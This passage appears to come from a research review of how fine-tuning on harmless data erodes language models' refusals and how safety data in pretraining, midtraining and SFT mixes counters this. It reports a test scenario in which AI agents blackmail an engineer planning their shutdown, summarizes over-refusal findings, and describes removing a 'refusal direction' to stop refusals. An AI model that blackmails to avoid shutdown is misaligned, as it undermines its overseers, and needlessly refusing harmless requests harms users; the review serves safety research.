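Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a different filter in *DataShield*. They measured how a chat model's internal activity differs between complying with a harmful request and refusing one, then scored each training example by how far its answer would shift the model toward compliance. In Dolly, brainstorming and open questions scored high, while classification and questions about a given passage scored low. High-scoring answers were usually longer, whereas SafeTulu's filter tended to remove shorter ones, so developers can't reliably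 identify the damaging examples by length or subject matter.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 Alpaca or Dolly examples. The table gives the success rate for Llama-3.1-8B on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| All 10,000 examples | 61.8% | 80.5% |
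| Filter of He and colleagues | 52.0% | 71.5% |
| DataShield filter | 32.5% | 47.0% |

DataShield's filter prevented more than half of the damage from Alpaca and almost half from Dolly. The model still ended up three to four times as likely to comply as before fine-tuning, so the remaining 80% of the data must also weaken refusals.

### The refusal direction and linear probes

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which can be treated as a point in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these states over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

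r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The result, r, is called the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues removed the part of each hidden state that lay along r, 13 chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added r to the hidden states, the models refused even harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

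They measured r in the template, the fixed tokens that chat software adds after every request to mark the start of the assistant's turn. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this position with the last token of the request. Hidden states at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even if the model then complied, while those at the end of the template clustered by whether the model would refuse.

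A linear probe makes such comparisons more precise. Researchers fit one weight for each number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. They can then apply the same weights to the model after fine-tuning. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests are as far apart as before, the model still represents the difference in the same way.

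### Probes in 138 fine-tuned models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used frozen probes to examine what happens inside models when fine-tuning on harmless data weakens their refusals. The models might lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or they might keep it but refuse less often, and refusal rates would look the same in both cases.

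The study fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, on five datasets. Three of the datasets contain general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), and two contain narrower tasks (school mathematics and medical exam questions). Most runs used LoRA and 1,600 training examples, with three seeds for every combination of model and dataset. The study also fully fine-tuned two of the models on the three general instruction datasets, bringing the total to 138 fine-tuned models.

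Cao and colleagues counted a model's refusals as weakened if its harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 81 of the 90 runs on instruction data but only 3 of the 48 on task data, all three of them OLMo-2-13B models trained on school mathematics. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank both originally and after training on school mathematics, but after training on Alpaca, it began its answer with planning the heist.

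The test requests were mostly plainly worded, so task data could still make models more vulnerable to disguised requests, as it did in *GR-SAP*.

To measure how well a probe separated the two kinds of request, Cao and colleagues divided the gap between the average scores by the spread of the scores. They then expressed this separation relative to that of the original chat model, so a value of 1 means no change. The table shows some of the results.

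| Model | Harmful compliance, before → after (weakened runs) | End of request (all runs) | End of template (weakened runs) | End of template (other runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.7% → 34.0–59.0% | 1.00–1.06 | 0.27–0.34 | 0.89–1.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.7% → 53.5–84.4% | 0.98–1.05 | 0.23–0.26 | none |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% → 46.2–91.7% | 1.00–1.07 | 0.44–0.49 | 0.69–0.96 |
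| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% → 11.8–47.6% | 0.97–1.04 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.46–0.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% → 13.2–21.9% | 1.00–1.02 | 0.57–0.76 | 0.88–0.99 |

The separation between the representations of harmful and harmless requests, measured at the last token of the request, stayed close to its original level in all 138 models. Even a Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests represented them as clearly different from harmless ones.

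At the last token of the template, the separation fell to a median of 0.38 in models with weakened refusals, compared with 0.87 in the others. The gap between the average scores shrank to about 53% of its original size, and the spread grew by about 30%. Harmful requests moved toward the harmless side, but harmless requests did not move. With the original cutoff, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

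Models with larger increases in harmful compliance had less separation left at the end of the template. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between the increase and the remaining separation was −0.87, where −1 would mean that a larger increase always came with less separation. For separation measured at the end of the request, the correlation was only 0.16.

The same pattern held for individual requests. On a scale where 0 is the original average for harmless requests and 1 is the original average for harmful ones, the median at the end of the template was 0.62 for requests the models refused and 0.39 for those they complied with. At the end of the request, the ones they complied with were still at 0.95.

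The change also happened early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, median separation at the end of the template had fallen to 0.50 after 200 training examples. By then, harmful compliance had risen by 9 points, out of an eventual 22.

Fine-tuning is expected to change the hidden state at the end of the template somewhat, because the model computes the first token of its answer from that state and fine-tuning trains it on new answers. Cao and colleagues checked this with a probe for whether a request was long or short, a distinction unrelated to harm. The length probe's separation at the end of the template also fell, to 0.58 in models with weakened refusals and 0.72 in the others. Fine-tuning therefore changes the hidden state there in general, but the harm probe's separation tracked refusal much more closely than the length probe's did.

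Part of the drop also reflects a change in how the information is arranged rather than its loss. Cao and colleagues fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model, and in models with weakened refusals it recovered a separation of 0.67 at the end of the template. The frozen probe still scored most harmful requests higher than harmless ones, so a new cutoff would restore much of its accuracy.

The result at the end of the request is less clear on unfamiliar data. The harmful and harmless requests in the main test came from different collections, so a probe could partly learn to recognize the collection. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models. In models with weakened refusals, separation on this data fell to a median of 0.84 at the end of the request and much further, to 0.46, at the end of the template.

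### What probes reveal about refusal

The results suggest that fine-tuned models still detect harmful requests but refuse them less often. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B, where fine-tuning on harmless data shifted the model's internal representations of harmful requests much further toward compliance than toward harmlessness. Reasoning models tested by In and colleagues showed the same mismatch, complying with requests they could identify as harmful.

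This would help explain why small repairs can work. If the distinction is still there after fine-tuning, a few hundred refusals may only need to make the model act on it, rather than teach the model again which requests are harmful. That would fit the large effect of the few hundred safety examples that Hsiung and colleagues added to their chat summaries. However, Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the information that remains at the end of the request helps restore refusals.

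A probe can find information in a hidden state even if the model doesn't use it. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of these methods, puts it, "Decodability is not causality." For example, the length probe could read a request's length quite accurately from the end of the template, even though length should have no bearing on whether to refuse. The change at that position could therefore cause the weaker refusals or merely accompany them, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

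Experiments that change a model's hidden states and observe its behavior give stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues gave chat models harmless requests, then asked whether each request could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along a harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the request, changed the models' answers from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", although it made the models refuse the same kind of request when no question followed. These models seem to use separate information about harm and refusal, but Zhao and colleagues ran this test on the original chat models, before any harmless fine-tuning had weakened their refusals.

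## Safety material introduced before instruction tuning

If general instruction data can weaken refusals that a model has already learned, developers might do better to introduce safety material earlier, during pretraining or midtraining. The general data still comes later, but the early material can be thousands of times larger than a typical safety set, and much of it explains why something is harmful instead of only showing a refusal.

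### Safety text in pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model then rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3, adding context. For instance, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles, which they call moral education.

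Finally, they inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful text. The model learned to predict the tag near harmful content, so a search during generation could discard continuations that made the tag likely.

Every model then went through instruction tuning on general conversations and safety examples, about 10% of them refusals. Afterward, all the models had low attack success rates, including the one with ordinary pretraining. The differences appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned the models further on school mathematics.

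| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues also added | 25.1% |
| Moral education also added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags also added | about 8% |

Removing all the harmful pages made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. This fits the earlier evidence that a model gets much of its ability to recognize harmful requests from pretraining.

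The tags also worked much better in pretraining. A model trained with them only in instruction tuning had an attack success rate of about 30% after the mathematics training. However, that model was also trained on far less tagged text, so the amount may matter as well as the timing.

The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest effect on helpfulness, but its results section reports no loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

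The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or harm people, and a model might learn from them that this is how an AI behaves. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later post-training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them. The scores measure how the AI itself would act, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

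### How Safety Mid-Training makes its data

*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of early safety material followed by general data. It mainly uses the Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The initial dataset contained about 185,000 prompts from public datasets, including Alpaca, Dolly, BeaverTails and WildJailbreak. About 77% of the prompts were safe. A quarter of the unsafe ones hid the harm in a role-play, a fictional scenario or coded language. Each prompt had a reference answer.

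The base model first wrote a short document about each prompt, under seven fixed headings: the task, the goal, relevant knowledge, constraints, possible consequences, the best way to respond, and how to check the facts. For a prompt about how to give someone bruises, the document explains what bruises are and that causing them deliberately is assault. It recommends declining and suggests legitimate alternatives in case the user is interested in something like theatrical makeup.

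The same model then used the document and the reference answer to write a reasoning trace and a final answer. The trace covers the user's intent, then the relevant facts, then the consequences of answering. Traces for ordinary requests follow the same steps. One about reducing food waste, for example, includes the sentence "There is no dual-use risk or harmful misuse pathway here."

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the results. Zhao and colleagues kept only those that passed every check and scored at least 4 out of 5 for quality. If no attempt was good enough, the base model tried again with the judge's feedback, for up to three rounds. This produced about 367,000 records totaling about 200 million tokens. Each base model trained on them once, in roughly 1,000 weight updates.

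The documents are plain text, but the traces and answers use the chat format, with a system prompt, a user's request and the assistant's reply. Since 23% of the prompts are unsafe, the midtraining data contains roughly 42,000 refusals in the same format as the later fine-tuning examples, about 20 times as many as in the full safety set of Bianchi and colleagues. The experiment therefore resembles a very large mixed run followed by a small general one. Leaving out the documents barely changed the results.

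### Ten thousand examples afterward

Zhao and colleagues next ran supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, using 9,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. The mix was either all safety data, half safety and half general data, or all general data. The general examples came from Alpaca, Dolly, school mathematics and UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations.

They compared their method with midtraining on data from Safety Pretraining (about 2.7 billion tokens) and Alignment Pretraining (about 1.3 billion tokens). They also fine-tuned base models that had no midtraining on answers written by either the base model or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the average attack success rate of Qwen3-4B on seven tests.

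| Before SFT | All safety | Half and half | All general |
|---|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, Claude's answers in SFT | 26.8% | 22.8% | 29.1% |
| No midtraining, model's own answers in SFT | 9.9% | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| Safety Pretraining data | 4.8% | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| Alignment Pretraining data | 6.0% | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| Safety Mid-Training | 4.5% | 5.5% | 7.6% |

Safety Mid-Training gave the lowest attack success rate with every SFT mix. When the SFT data changed from half safety data to all general data, its rate rose by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for the Safety Pretraining data and 7.2 for the Alignment Pretraining data.

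Those two baselines differ considerably from the original methods. Zhao and colleagues used the data to continue training a finished base model, whereas Maini and colleagues included it in pretraining from the start. For SFT, both baselines used a batch size of 16 instead of 64, and answers written by a model that had been through a version of Safety Mid-Training. Most of the Alignment Pretraining data is about how AI systems behave, so it has less to do with harmful requests.

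The base model fine-tuned on its own answers is a more revealing comparison. Its attack success rose by 2.8 points, almost the same as with Safety Mid-Training. With at most 300 prompts per test, such a small difference could easily be chance. The results for all three sizes show a clearer pattern:

| Model | Midtraining | Before SFT | Half and half | All general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | No | 30.4% | 17.2% | 26.3% |
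| 1.7B | Yes | 8.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| 4B | No | 34.1% | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| 4B | Yes | 6.6% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| 8B | No | 25.4% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| 8B | Yes | 4.9% | 3.4% | 5.1% |

General-only SFT raised the midtrained models' attack success by at most 2.8 points over its level before SFT. This is good evidence that the models kept refusing after training on 9,000 general examples. The evidence that midtraining makes a model less sensitive to the SFT mix is weaker, because replacing the safety half with general data made a large difference only to the smallest model without midtraining. The 8-billion-parameter model without midtraining became slightly safer.

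General-only SFT even made the models without midtraining safer than they had been before any SFT. The most likely reason is that every example included a system prompt instructing the model to be a "helpful and safe" assistant and a reasoning trace about the user's intent and the consequences of answering. Such examples give the model practice at the reasoning it needs when a request is harmful. Plain Alpaca answers don't, so a customer's ordinary fine-tuning data could reduce safety more than this experiment suggests.

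The 4-billion-parameter model without midtraining also had an unusual result. After general-only SFT on its own answers, it complied with 4.7% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, compared with 71.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 62.7% for the 8-billion-parameter one. With midtraining, it complied with 22.3%. The averages above exclude WildJailbreak because the midtraining data draws on the same source.

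### Who writes the data

Zhao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the midtraining data. Before SFT, this worked about as well as having each base model write its own. After general-only SFT, attack success rates averaged across the separate tests were 21.3%, 16.2% and 9.9% for the three sizes, from smallest to largest. Without midtraining, they were 26.3%, 13.6% and 11.6%. Most of the protection was gone, even though the midtraining had covered the same prompts in the same format.

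One possible explanation is that a model's own text is already close to what it would produce, so training on it requires smaller changes, and later training disturbs these less. The SFT answers may also have differed between the two versions, which would make the comparison less reliable.

When the midtrained 4-billion-parameter model learned from Claude's SFT answers instead of its own, its average attack success across the three mixes rose from 5.9% to 9.4%. That was still far below the 26.2% for the base model trained on Claude's answers, so the benefit of midtraining doesn't depend entirely on the models writing their own SFT data.

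### The share of unsafe prompts in midtraining

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the size of the midtraining data fixed and varied the share of unsafe prompts. They tested Qwen3-4B without SFT. They averaged the attack success rate over HarmBench, AdvBench and WildJailbreak, and general ability over three tests.

| Unsafe prompts | Attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | General ability |
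|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.6% | 1.1% | 80.2% |
| 25% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 79.9% |
| 75% | 4.7% | 34.9% | 79.8% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 45.0% |

They chose 25% as the best balance. Going from 25% to 50% doubled over-refusal and did not improve safety. Going to 75% reduced attack success but raised over-refusal to about a third. With only unsafe prompts, the model refused nearly everything, which explains both the perfect safety score and the collapse in general ability.

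The tested shares are far apart, so the best share could lie anywhere between 0% and 50%. The total was also fixed, so the number of unsafe prompts rose with their share. Without any unsafe prompts, general examples that reason about intent and consequences did nothing for safety in midtraining, although similar examples seemed to help in SFT.

More safety data also didn't lower attack success in some of the SFT runs. When Qwen3-4B trained on Claude's answers without midtraining, attack success was 22.8% with half safety data and 26.8% with all safety data. For the 1.7-billion-parameter base model trained on its own answers, it rose from 17.2% to 18.7%. These were single comparisons, and the second difference is small, but they are further evidence that a larger safety set doesn't reliably make a model safer.

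### Does the stage itself matter?

Zhao and colleagues also used their reasoning traces directly as SFT data for the 4-billion-parameter base model. Attack success was 22.8%, compared with 7.5% when they used the same traces for midtraining. They conclude that much of the benefit comes from the stage at which the traces are introduced.

But both runs train the same base model directly, so the two "stages" differ only in their training recipe. Midtraining packs records together, goes through them once and computes the loss on every token, including the request. In this study, SFT normally makes three passes and computes the loss only on the assistant's reply. Any of these differences could affect the results. On WildJailbreak, the result was reversed, with 3.3% attack success after direct SFT and 28.7% after midtraining.

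The advantage of midtraining also persisted under reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. They trained on either a mix of safety and general prompts or general prompts alone, which earned no reward for safety. Using general prompts alone instead of the mix lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter base model and by 1.4 points for the midtrained model. This gap is much larger than in SFT and supports the idea that early safety training can last.

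### Documents about how an AI should act

Early documents can also describe the character a developer wants a model to have. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. One of their main tests is a fictional scenario in which an AI agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and the agent has the means to blackmail him.

Researchers trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories were not about blackmail. The models then went through SFT on a small, generic set of chats. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate after SFT was 19%, compared with 65% for a model not trained on the documents. The effect therefore survived training on a small amount of mostly general data.

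Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. However, that training used tasks chosen to teach harmlessness, so it would have tended to reinforce what the model learned from the early documents. The result doesn't show how a long period of general training would affect the improvement.

Experiments with chat data suggest why documents might help. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI passes up a chance to misbehave, in situations much like the tests, reduced misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger version of this second dataset, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

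A set of just 3 million tokens, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked equally well. Much of its benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The content of the explanations mattered more than the number of answers, as with Kim and Kim's reason-only refusals.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) had less encouraging results. The researchers took a base model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and trained it on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) from Tice and colleagues. One version was trained on stories in which an AI chooses well, another on stories in which it chooses badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning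 questions, with no safety training.

The researchers tested the models on three kinds of task:

- On multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues about AI systems in invented scenarios, the models came out in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than in the original study.
- In chat tests, the models trained on good and bad stories usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model with no stories.
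- In tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of all three were not significantly different.

In one chat test, the model trained on stories of bad behavior did better than the one trained on stories of good behavior. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story may make the model more aware of alignment, which then helps it learn good behavior in later training. If so, it matters more that the stories are about alignment than whether the behavior in them is good or bad.

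These results are compatible with Anthropic's because the experiments differed. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about a particular assistant and its principles, while OpenAI used stories about AI systems in general. OpenAI's later training also focused only on reasoning, and the models had no safety examples to connect the stories to their own behavior.

### When later examples contradict the documents

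Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) proposed *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which, before alignment training, a model trains on documents derived from a specification of how it should behave. They found that these documents can shape how the model generalizes from its alignment training. The examples in that training can often fit several motives. For example, an assistant that always chooses the cheapest supplier might be saving its client money or following a rule that happens to favor that supplier.

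Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how robust such effects are. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The AI can follow a charter with rules about skill and sharing work fairly, or it can choose the cheapest crew. The task is unrelated to refusing harmful requests, but it has the advantage that a model can't already know the charter from pretraining.

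The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and had three stages:

1. The model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.
2. It then trained on about 100 million tokens of general instruction data.
3. Finally, it trained on 8,192 examples of assigning crews. In all of them, the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

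When the researchers tested the model on cases where the two motives led to different choices, it followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-maximizing dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents therefore determined how each model generalized from the same examples, even after training on a large amount of general instruction data.

Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 final examples, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflicted and the answer went against the documents. The charter-trained model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The profit-trained model's preferred choice fell from 92% to 46%. (The paper gives the amount of conflicting data for the charter experiments as 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in an appendix, but the number of examples is clear.)

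More midtraining made the model only slightly more resistant to the conflicting examples. In ordinary conversation, the researchers could hardly tell the two charter-trained models apart, because both still gave answers that showed knowledge of the charter and favored following rules over making a profit. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change. Similarly, models with weakened refusals can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

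Documents alone were also a weak way to teach rules that the final examples never used. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the final examples, which this time openly favored the charter over price. Midtraining raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules from 19% to 53%, but raised it only from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules in general terms instead of giving worked examples.

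Most conditions had only one training run, but the drop from 90% to 13% is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs, and the researchers saw the same pattern in two smaller models. They note that AI companies may have better methods.

### Silent and contradicting data

The two midtraining studies seem to disagree because their later examples teach different things about the behavior in question. Zhao and colleagues used 9,000 general examples that didn't cover harmful requests, and refusals survived. In the other study, 164 examples that directly contradicted the charter overturned the effect of 190 million tokens.

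The gradient inner products described earlier may be close to zero for silent examples, so thousands of steps on them can have very little effect on the desired behavior. The inner products are negative for contradicting examples, and every step on one makes the desired behavior less likely.

This also makes 2% a misleading measure of the 164 examples' influence. The other 8,028 final examples fit both motives equally well, so they did little to train the model toward either. Only the 164 distinguished the motives, and all of them favored price. They were also in the same format as the test and came after the documents.

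The ship experiment supports this explanation. The charter's influence persisted through 100 million tokens of general instruction data and thousands of neutral crew assignments, and collapsed only when the data included examples that contradicted the charter. Refusals showed a similar contrast in experiments by Qi and colleagues on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where ten openly harmful examples did far more damage than the full Alpaca dataset.

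Training data that doesn't mention a rule can still weaken a model's tendency to follow it. Baines and colleagues also invented a version of the programming language Python with eight new rules, and described all of them in midtraining documents. The later training examples used only four of the rules, and the models followed the other four less often as they trained on these examples. Nothing in the examples indicated that those four rules were wrong, but a model may learn to write without a rule by training on code that never uses it.

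General instruction data can similarly strengthen a model's habit of complying, even though it rarely shows an assistant helping with something harmful and so seems unrelated to refusal. Whether such data preserves or weakens refusals may depend on details such as whether the examples include reasoning about consequences, as the reasoning traces in Zhao and colleagues' examples did even for harmless requests.

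A dataset can also accidentally include a few examples that contradict the safety training, as Zong and colleagues found in LLaVA's training data. Zhao and colleagues didn't add examples of harmful compliance to their general mix, so their results don't show how well midtrained refusals would persist after training on such examples.

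## What model developers report about their own mixes

Most of the experiments described so far used small training sets. Model developers train on far more data, and some have published what happened when they changed the amount of safety data. Their results come from realistic conditions, but developers rarely change one thing at a time, and many disclose only part of their data.

### Safety data in Llama 2

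While developing Llama 2-Chat in 2023, Meta ran an experiment with the same design as Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, at about fifty times the scale. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety samples. These percentages are fractions of Meta's safety data, so the safety share of each mix was much lower.

| Safety data used | Safety samples | Safety share of the mix |
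|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | about 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 25% | about 25,000 | 2.7% |
| 50% | about 50,000 | 5.3% |
| 100% | about 100,000 | 10% |

(Meta's description is unclear about the stage. It refers to data for reinforcement learning, but also says that it fine-tuned the pretrained model for two epochs, as in SFT.)

Meta scored the answers with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much they would like a new one. As Meta increased the safety data, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Very low safety scores, which mark the answers most likely to be harmful, gradually disappeared. Meta suggests that helpfulness held steady because the mix already had plenty of helpfulness data.

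Although the average stayed steady, some answers were bad. In one prompt, the user asks the model to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is "an abomination", then invites her out for a slice. The five models trained on less safety data played along. The model trained on all of it declined the invitation and objected to the word "abomination". Its answer scored 0.04 for helpfulness, compared with 0.81 for the answer from the model trained on half the safety data.

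Meta also counted false refusals, which increased in a way that testing only ordinary prompts would have barely shown. On ordinary prompts, they rose from one case to eight (0.006% to 0.05%). On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas crack (a candy), they rose from 15% to 27%, or about 25 more prompts.

The safety score may favor excessive caution. For instance, an explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness but only 0.21 for safety. Some of the rise in the average could therefore come from models avoiding sensitive but harmless topics.

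The number of safety samples and their share of the mix rose together, so this experiment can't separate their effects. Comparing the 1% mix with one of the mixes in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs could in principle help, because the two have the same number of safety examples but the share in the 1% mix is about one-fortieth as large. However, the two projects used different models, prompts and scores.

Meta chose not to filter toxic text heavily from Llama 2's pretraining data, and reports that models with less filtered pretraining data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. It gives no figures, but Maini and colleagues similarly found that removing all harmful web pages made a model less safe.

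### Model size in Llama 3

In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta says that smaller models need a larger share of safety data. Meta added borderline examples to the safety data to help the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

The evidence is a scatter plot of models trained on different mixes of safety and helpfulness data. It plots each model's violation rate, which is how often its answers break Meta's safety rules, against its false refusal rate. The best mixes keep both rates low. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe, and Meta found it harder to keep both rates low in the smaller model. Meta says this is because larger models are better at telling adversarial requests from borderline ones.

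Meta doesn't give the safety share for each point, so readers can't tell how much more safety data the smaller model needed.

Open models provide a rough check on Meta's claim, because some developers train two sizes on nearly the same data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models on the same mix, and they averaged 93.1 and 94.4 across six safety tests. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning models scored 65.8 and 64.8 after SFT on almost identical mixes. Size made little difference in either case, which suggests that a developer can't assume a larger model will be safer at the same safety share. These results don't refute Meta's claim, since Tülu 3's scores are close to the maximum and an average over several tests can hide a change in over-refusal.

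### Removing the safety data from Tülu 3

Tülu 3's SFT mix has 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (11.8%) are safety prompts. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contribute 50,000 each. The other 10,983 come from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline, including some that are incomplete or impossible to answer. CoCoNot also has contrasting requests that the model should answer, which Lambert and colleagues found helpful for preventing over-refusal.

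To measure the effect of the safety data, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model again without it.

| Test | Full mix | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| DROP (reading) | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
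| MATH (harder mathematics) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answers) | 12.4 | 12.4 |

The safety score fell by 18.4 points, while no other score changed by more than 1.9. The other eleven scores averaged 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it, so the safety data didn't reduce general ability here.

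Lambert and colleagues describe their safety data as "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that adding or removing it changes safety but leaves other skills about the same. Unlike some of the studies described earlier, they didn't measure the angle between gradients or weight changes. Their result also applies to one mix, in which other examples outnumbered safety examples by more than seven to one.

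The model still scored 74.7 without any of the safety sets. RLHFlow SFT V2, a model trained on another public mix, scored only 43.5, so Tülu 3's general data probably contains some refusals. One likely source is WildChat, a set of 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4. Lambert and colleagues removed 5.4% of the original WildChat data because it overlapped with their safety tests, which indicates that its users made some harmful requests.

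### The same safety data with less general data

Lambert and colleagues also removed parts of the general data, one at a time, while keeping all the safety examples. They did this to study other skills, but the experiment also tests whether the proportion of safety examples in the mix matters when their number stays the same.

| Data removed | Safety share | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 93.1 |
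| WildChat | 13.2% | 95.2 |
| Tasks written for invented people | about 17% | 93.9 |
| Mathematics | about 18% | 93.5 |

(The shares follow from the published counts, assuming that each run left out every dataset of the named kind.)

The content of the general data seems to matter more than the share of safety data in the mix. Removing mathematics raised that share by more than half but improved the score by only 0.4 points, while removing WildChat hardly changed the share and produced the largest improvement. This is plausible because WildChat includes some harmful requests, and mathematics problems have little to do with them.

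The differences are small, though, and each comes from one comparison. The full mix already scored 93.1, which left little room for improvement. No comparison removed much more than a third of the mix, so a much larger general set could still dilute the safety data.

### When safety data costs ability

Tülu 3's result seems to conflict with experiments in which full-weight safety tuning sharply reduced general ability. One likely reason is the share of safety data, which was at least a sixth of the training mix in those experiments. The most severe losses came when training used only safety data.

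When choosing the data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tested a mix that was nearly half safety data. They started with a base mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. They did this for both ordinary chat models and reasoning models.

| Test | Chat model: base → with safety data | Reasoning model: base → with safety data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.0 → 51.7 | 52.4 → 53.8 |
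| BigBenchHard | 29.5 → 28.3 | 48.7 → 49.7 |
| MATH | 6.6 → 6.5 | 74.6 → 74.2 |
| HumanEval | 23.2 → 14.0 | 35.4 → 31.7 |
| IFEval | 61.7 → 56.0 | 35.7 → 40.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 5.8 → 6.8 | 19.0 → 33.0 |
| Average of all tests | 29.0 → 27.0 | 39.2 → 40.9 |

In the chat model, safety data lowered the average score more than any other category. Most of the drop was in programming and instruction following. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the model solved 15 fewer. But adding examples of precise instruction following lowered the HumanEval score almost as much, to 14.6, so some of the loss may come from adding any large dataset that isn't about programming.

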